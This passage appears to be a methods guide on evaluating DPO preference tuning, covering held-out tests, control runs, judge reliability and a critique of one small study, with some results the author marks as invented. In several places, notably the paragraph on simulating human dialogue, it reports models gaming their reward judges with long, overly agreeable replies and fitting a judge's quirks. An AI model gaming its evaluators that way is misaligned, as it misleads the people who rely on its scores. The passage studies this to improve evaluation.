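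A development score needs some protection against shortcuts. A model writing hospital summaries can most easily reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall. Liu and colleagues therefore considered only checkpoints that met three conditions, and picked the one with the lowest error rate. At least 80% of a checkpoint's summaries had to pass a basic quality check, their average length had to be at least 95% of the original model's, and they could contain, on average, at most half a claim fewer than the original model's.

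The team then runs the final test once, on the chosen checkpoint. The hospital study shows why a second, untouched test is valuable. On the 20 test patients, GPT-4o labeled 11.6% of the original model's claims and 6.4% of the tuned model's as contradicted by the records. The researchers then settled every detail of a test on 1,000 other patients before looking at any results. In that test, the rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2%. The improvement was real but far smaller, probably because the new records differed from the training data.

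Last, the team reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the final test. Two promise a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow. Nobody had planned a test for this, so the team writes 200 new questions about refunds and counts the false promises in the model's answers from before and after tuning.

These are the invented results for the five claims. The fourth claim takes two rows, because it covers both other people and other kinds of prompt:

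| Claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits its training pairs | Reward accuracy on the training pairs | 84% | Supported |
| It fits new pairs from the same source | Reward accuracy on pairs from the 400 final prompts | 66% (interval 61% to 71%) | Supported |
| People prefer its answers to the old model's | Blind comparison on 300 new customer questions | 122 wins, 78 losses, 100 ties: 61% (54% to 67%) | Supported |
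| The gain holds for other people | The same comparison, with customers as judges | 54% (47% to 61%) | Inconclusive |
| The gain holds on other prompts | Blind comparison on 300 questions from suppliers | 48% (41% to 55%) | Not supported |
| It meets written standards | Harmful requests, and questions about refunds | Harmful help on 4 of 300 requests (3 before); false promises on 12% of refund questions (3% before) | Not met |

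The team can now say that support staff prefer how the tuned model answers customers' questions, but not that customers do. It shouldn't release the model until it has fixed the refund problem. If it adds pairs about refunds and trains again, it will need new final prompts.

### Control runs

The comparison shows that staff prefer the new model but not why. The gain might come from the preferences or just from more training on well-written answers. Control runs help to tell these apart:

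| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The model just before DPO as the baseline | An earlier stage, such as SFT, produced the gain |
| SFT on the chosen answers alone | Copying good answers would have worked as well |
| DPO with shuffled preference labels | Any further training on these answers would have worked |
| Comparison at equal length | The judges simply liked longer answers |
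| Several training seeds | One lucky run produced the gain |

The extra training is fairly quick. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) report in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* that one epoch of DPO on 11,000 pairs took four hours for a model of this size on A100 hardware. At that speed, the SFT run, the shuffled run and two extra seeds would take well under a day.

The team doesn't need to train a baseline if it has kept the model from just before DPO. *MixDPO* (2026) uses such a baseline, an SFT model trained on the same dataset.

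The team shuffles the labels by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which answer counts as chosen. About half the labels stay the same, but overall the data no longer favours the answers that staff preferred. A stricter version preserves simple patterns in the data. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes one for single-word choices that keeps the frequency of each chosen word the same. The shop could do this for length. If staff chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, the team would mark the longer answer as chosen in a random 65% of pairs. If training on these labels produced as large a gain as training on the real ones, the tuned model probably learned little more than to write longer answers.

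The hospital study includes both of the main training controls. A model that checked summaries against the patient's records supplied the preferences, and GPT-4o served as a separate judge. This is the share of claims that the records contradicted according to each judge:

| Model | Judge that supplied the preferences | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| SFT on the chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% |
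| DPO on random pairs | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| DPO on the real pairs | 1.3% | 7.4% |

The DPO figures are averages over three seeds. For the random pairs, Liu and colleagues chose both the two summaries and the preferred one at random, which goes a little further than shuffling labels. Neither control helped much, so most of the gain came from the preferences. But the gain was less than half as large when GPT-4o was the judge as when the judge was the one that had supplied the preferences, which suggests the model had partly learned that judge's quirks.

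SFT on the chosen answers can even make a model worse. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained. SFT trained it to imitate these weak answers, which lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5 because it could learn from the difference between each chosen answer and the even weaker rejected one.

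The same researchers tested this with a feature that a program can count. A small Llama model normally wrote about 6 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81, so DPO can push a preference far beyond anything in its data. When both answers had three headings, the model wrote 6.1, so DPO had almost no effect without a difference to learn from.

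Sometimes SFT is the better method. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered more than the gap between chosen and rejected ones, which suggests that copying very good answers may achieve much of the gain. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared the methods on school mathematics. SFT scored higher than DPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% against 49.1%) but lower with a 7-billion-parameter model (76.4% against 83.9%). The SFT models learned from reference solutions and the DPO models from pairs of model-written attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference step. Still, the reversal suggests that the shop should run its controls on the 7-billion-parameter model rather than a smaller, cheaper one.

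Shuffling can also show that a side effect has nothing to do with people's preferences. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers, giving more weight to those with more votes. The models got better at predicting preferences but worse at predicting what other people would write. When the same weights were assigned at random, the improvement disappeared but the decline was at least as large, so uneven weighting had caused the decline, whichever answers it favoured.

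Controlling for answer length can confirm a result or overturn it. In *MaPPO*, the new method raised the raw win rate from 57.0% to 62.1% and the length-controlled win rate from 33.8% to 39.1%, while the answers became slightly shorter, so length can't explain the gain. Yuan and colleagues found a weak link between how human-like an answer was and whether people preferred it, but the link vanished or reversed when they compared only answers of similar length, in bands of ten words.

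The final control is to repeat the training with different seeds and, ideally, subtract the baseline's score from the tuned model's within each seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe their own internal states, did this for five seeds. DPO raised the main score by 0.089 over SFT, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the gain was not due to one lucky run.

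The team should also check that its runs with different seeds differ. Li found that DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds, because the software ignored the seed when it ordered the training data.

A team that tries many methods and reports the best can mistake chance for improvement, even if it trains each method with several seeds. Li trained 19 variants of DPO with five seeds each. The best scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO, but no variant was significantly better after correcting for the 19 comparisons.

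### Reading a mixed set of results

Different measures often disagree, and the combination can point to the cause. Before interpreting a flat result, the team should check its interval.

| Result | Likeliest explanation | Test to separate it from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises on training pairs but not on held-out pairs | The model memorised its pairs | Ask staff to relabel 100 held-out pairs. If they often change their minds, noisy labels may be to blame |
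| Accuracy rises on both, but the win rate on new prompts is flat | The model ranks stored answers better without writing better ones | Measure KL divergence on new answers. A tiny value means that the model barely changed, and a large one suggests over-optimisation |
| The win rate rises with a model judge but not with people | The judge rewards length or style, or it labelled the pairs | Have an unrelated judge rescore the same answers, then compare answers of equal length |
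| People prefer the answers, but more of them are false | Raters can't see the errors | Give raters the sources and more time |
| The win rate rises only on familiar kinds of prompt | The model learned something specific to them | Check how raters scored the old answers elsewhere. If they were already good, there was little room for a gain |
| Shuffled labels work as well as real ones | Further training helps whatever the preferences | Run SFT on one randomly picked answer from each pair |
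| The win rate rises, but the model refuses fewer harmful requests | The pairs reward compliance | Test the shuffled run. If it also refuses less, further training of any kind may be the cause |

*MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a very small medical model. The gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers widened sharply, but accuracy hardly changed. The paper concludes that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not teach it new facts.

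In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), the training reward came from a small model judge, and the models learned to get high scores from it with very long, overly agreeable replies. The researchers added a reward based on length, but the models learned other ways to raise their scores. All of these methods worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had played no part in the training.

Asking the same judge again is much less useful than asking an unrelated one. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated verdicts from one model add little when its errors are correlated. They also found that a newer or larger judge isn't always better. Only one of the upgrades they tested between neighbouring models gave a robust improvement. If two judges disagree, the team needs human verdicts to resolve the disagreement.

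Li's experiments show a gain confined to familiar prompts. DPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 31.2% to 49.1%, but its average on three tests of general reasoning barely changed, going from 59.3% to 59.2%.

### A plan for 200 prompts

Suppose the team can afford to collect and judge answers to only 200 prompts. It can still test the model's fit to both old and new pairs. Splitting the data carefully and measuring accuracy on held-out pairs add no expense, because the team already has those answers.

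The team should probably use 150 of the 200 prompts for a blind comparison with the model before DPO. If a third are ties, the 100 decisive comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 64%. Using all 200 prompts would lower the detectable win rate only to 62%, so the other 50 are more useful in a safety check, with perhaps 30 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that sound risky. This leaves no prompts for choosing a checkpoint, so the team has to decide before training when to stop. It should also read all 200 answers.

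A small test is enough when the improvement is large. In the hospital study, two researchers each compared 50 pairs of summaries. In their 100 judgments, they found the tuned model's summary more faithful to the records 56 times and the original model's 18 times, and had no clear preference 26 times.

The reduced plan means giving up several claims:

- The team can't claim that the gain holds on other kinds of prompt or for other groups of people.
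- It can't claim that the model is safe. Even if none of the 30 harmful requests succeeds, the true rate could be nearly 10%.
- It can't rule out a small gain or a small loss if the comparison is inconclusive.
- It can't claim that the preferences caused the gain, or that the same training would work again.

The last limit, which is easy to overlook, is that a good result from one run describes only that particular model, and someone who repeats the recipe may get a noticeably different one. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two KTO runs that differed only in their seed scored 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 questions.

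### What one small study measured

Yu and colleagues' study resembles the shop's first attempt. They applied DPO to Dolphin 2.1, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 11,000 pairs from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. They describe these pairs as human-labelled, but *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4.

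Their training loss was 4.95 at step 500, jumped to 33.7 at step 4,500 and eventually fell as low as 0.015. They take the overall fall as a sign of effective learning. But an unchanged model has a loss of 0.69, and theirs was still 1.02 at step 11,500, so for a long stretch it seems to have fitted its pairs worse than before training. If each step used one pair, as the number of steps suggests, the lowest values came during the third pass through the data, when the model could have been memorising the pairs. The loss supports only the claim that the model eventually fitted its training pairs. They had set aside 2,750 pairs for validation, but they analyse only the training loss.

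They then gave both models the first 100 questions from a public dataset and measured how closely each answer matched a reference answer. The tuned model scored 0.23 on single-word overlap (ROUGE-1), and the original scored 0.30. Both scored 0.96 on similarity of meaning. The tuned model was ahead only on BLEU, where both scores were practically zero. None of these metrics measures which answer people would prefer.

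Yu and colleagues also read the answers and reported no significant improvement on these questions. Their main example shows how unreliable such a reading can be. When asked which government department the Met Office joined in July 2011, the tuned model named a department, while the original model gave only general facts about the Met Office. They judged both answers accurate and called the original model's answer satisfactory, although it didn't answer the question.

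For conversation, the researchers present two prompts, one asking for a joke about programming and the other for advice on learning to code. They prefer the tuned model's answer to both and write of its "superior performance". Two prompts are too few to support that claim or the paper's conclusion that DPO produces a model that "aligns closely with human judgment and expectations". The researchers do not test whether a gain holds for other people. They also do not test safety, even though they note that the original model is uncensored and may answer unethical questions.

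Two easy additions would have made the study much more informative. Measuring reward accuracy on the 2,750 validation pairs would have tested the model's fit to new pairs without generating any new answers. The team also already had both models' answers to 100 questions. A blind comparison of those answers by a few outsiders would probably have been enough to detect a large improvement.
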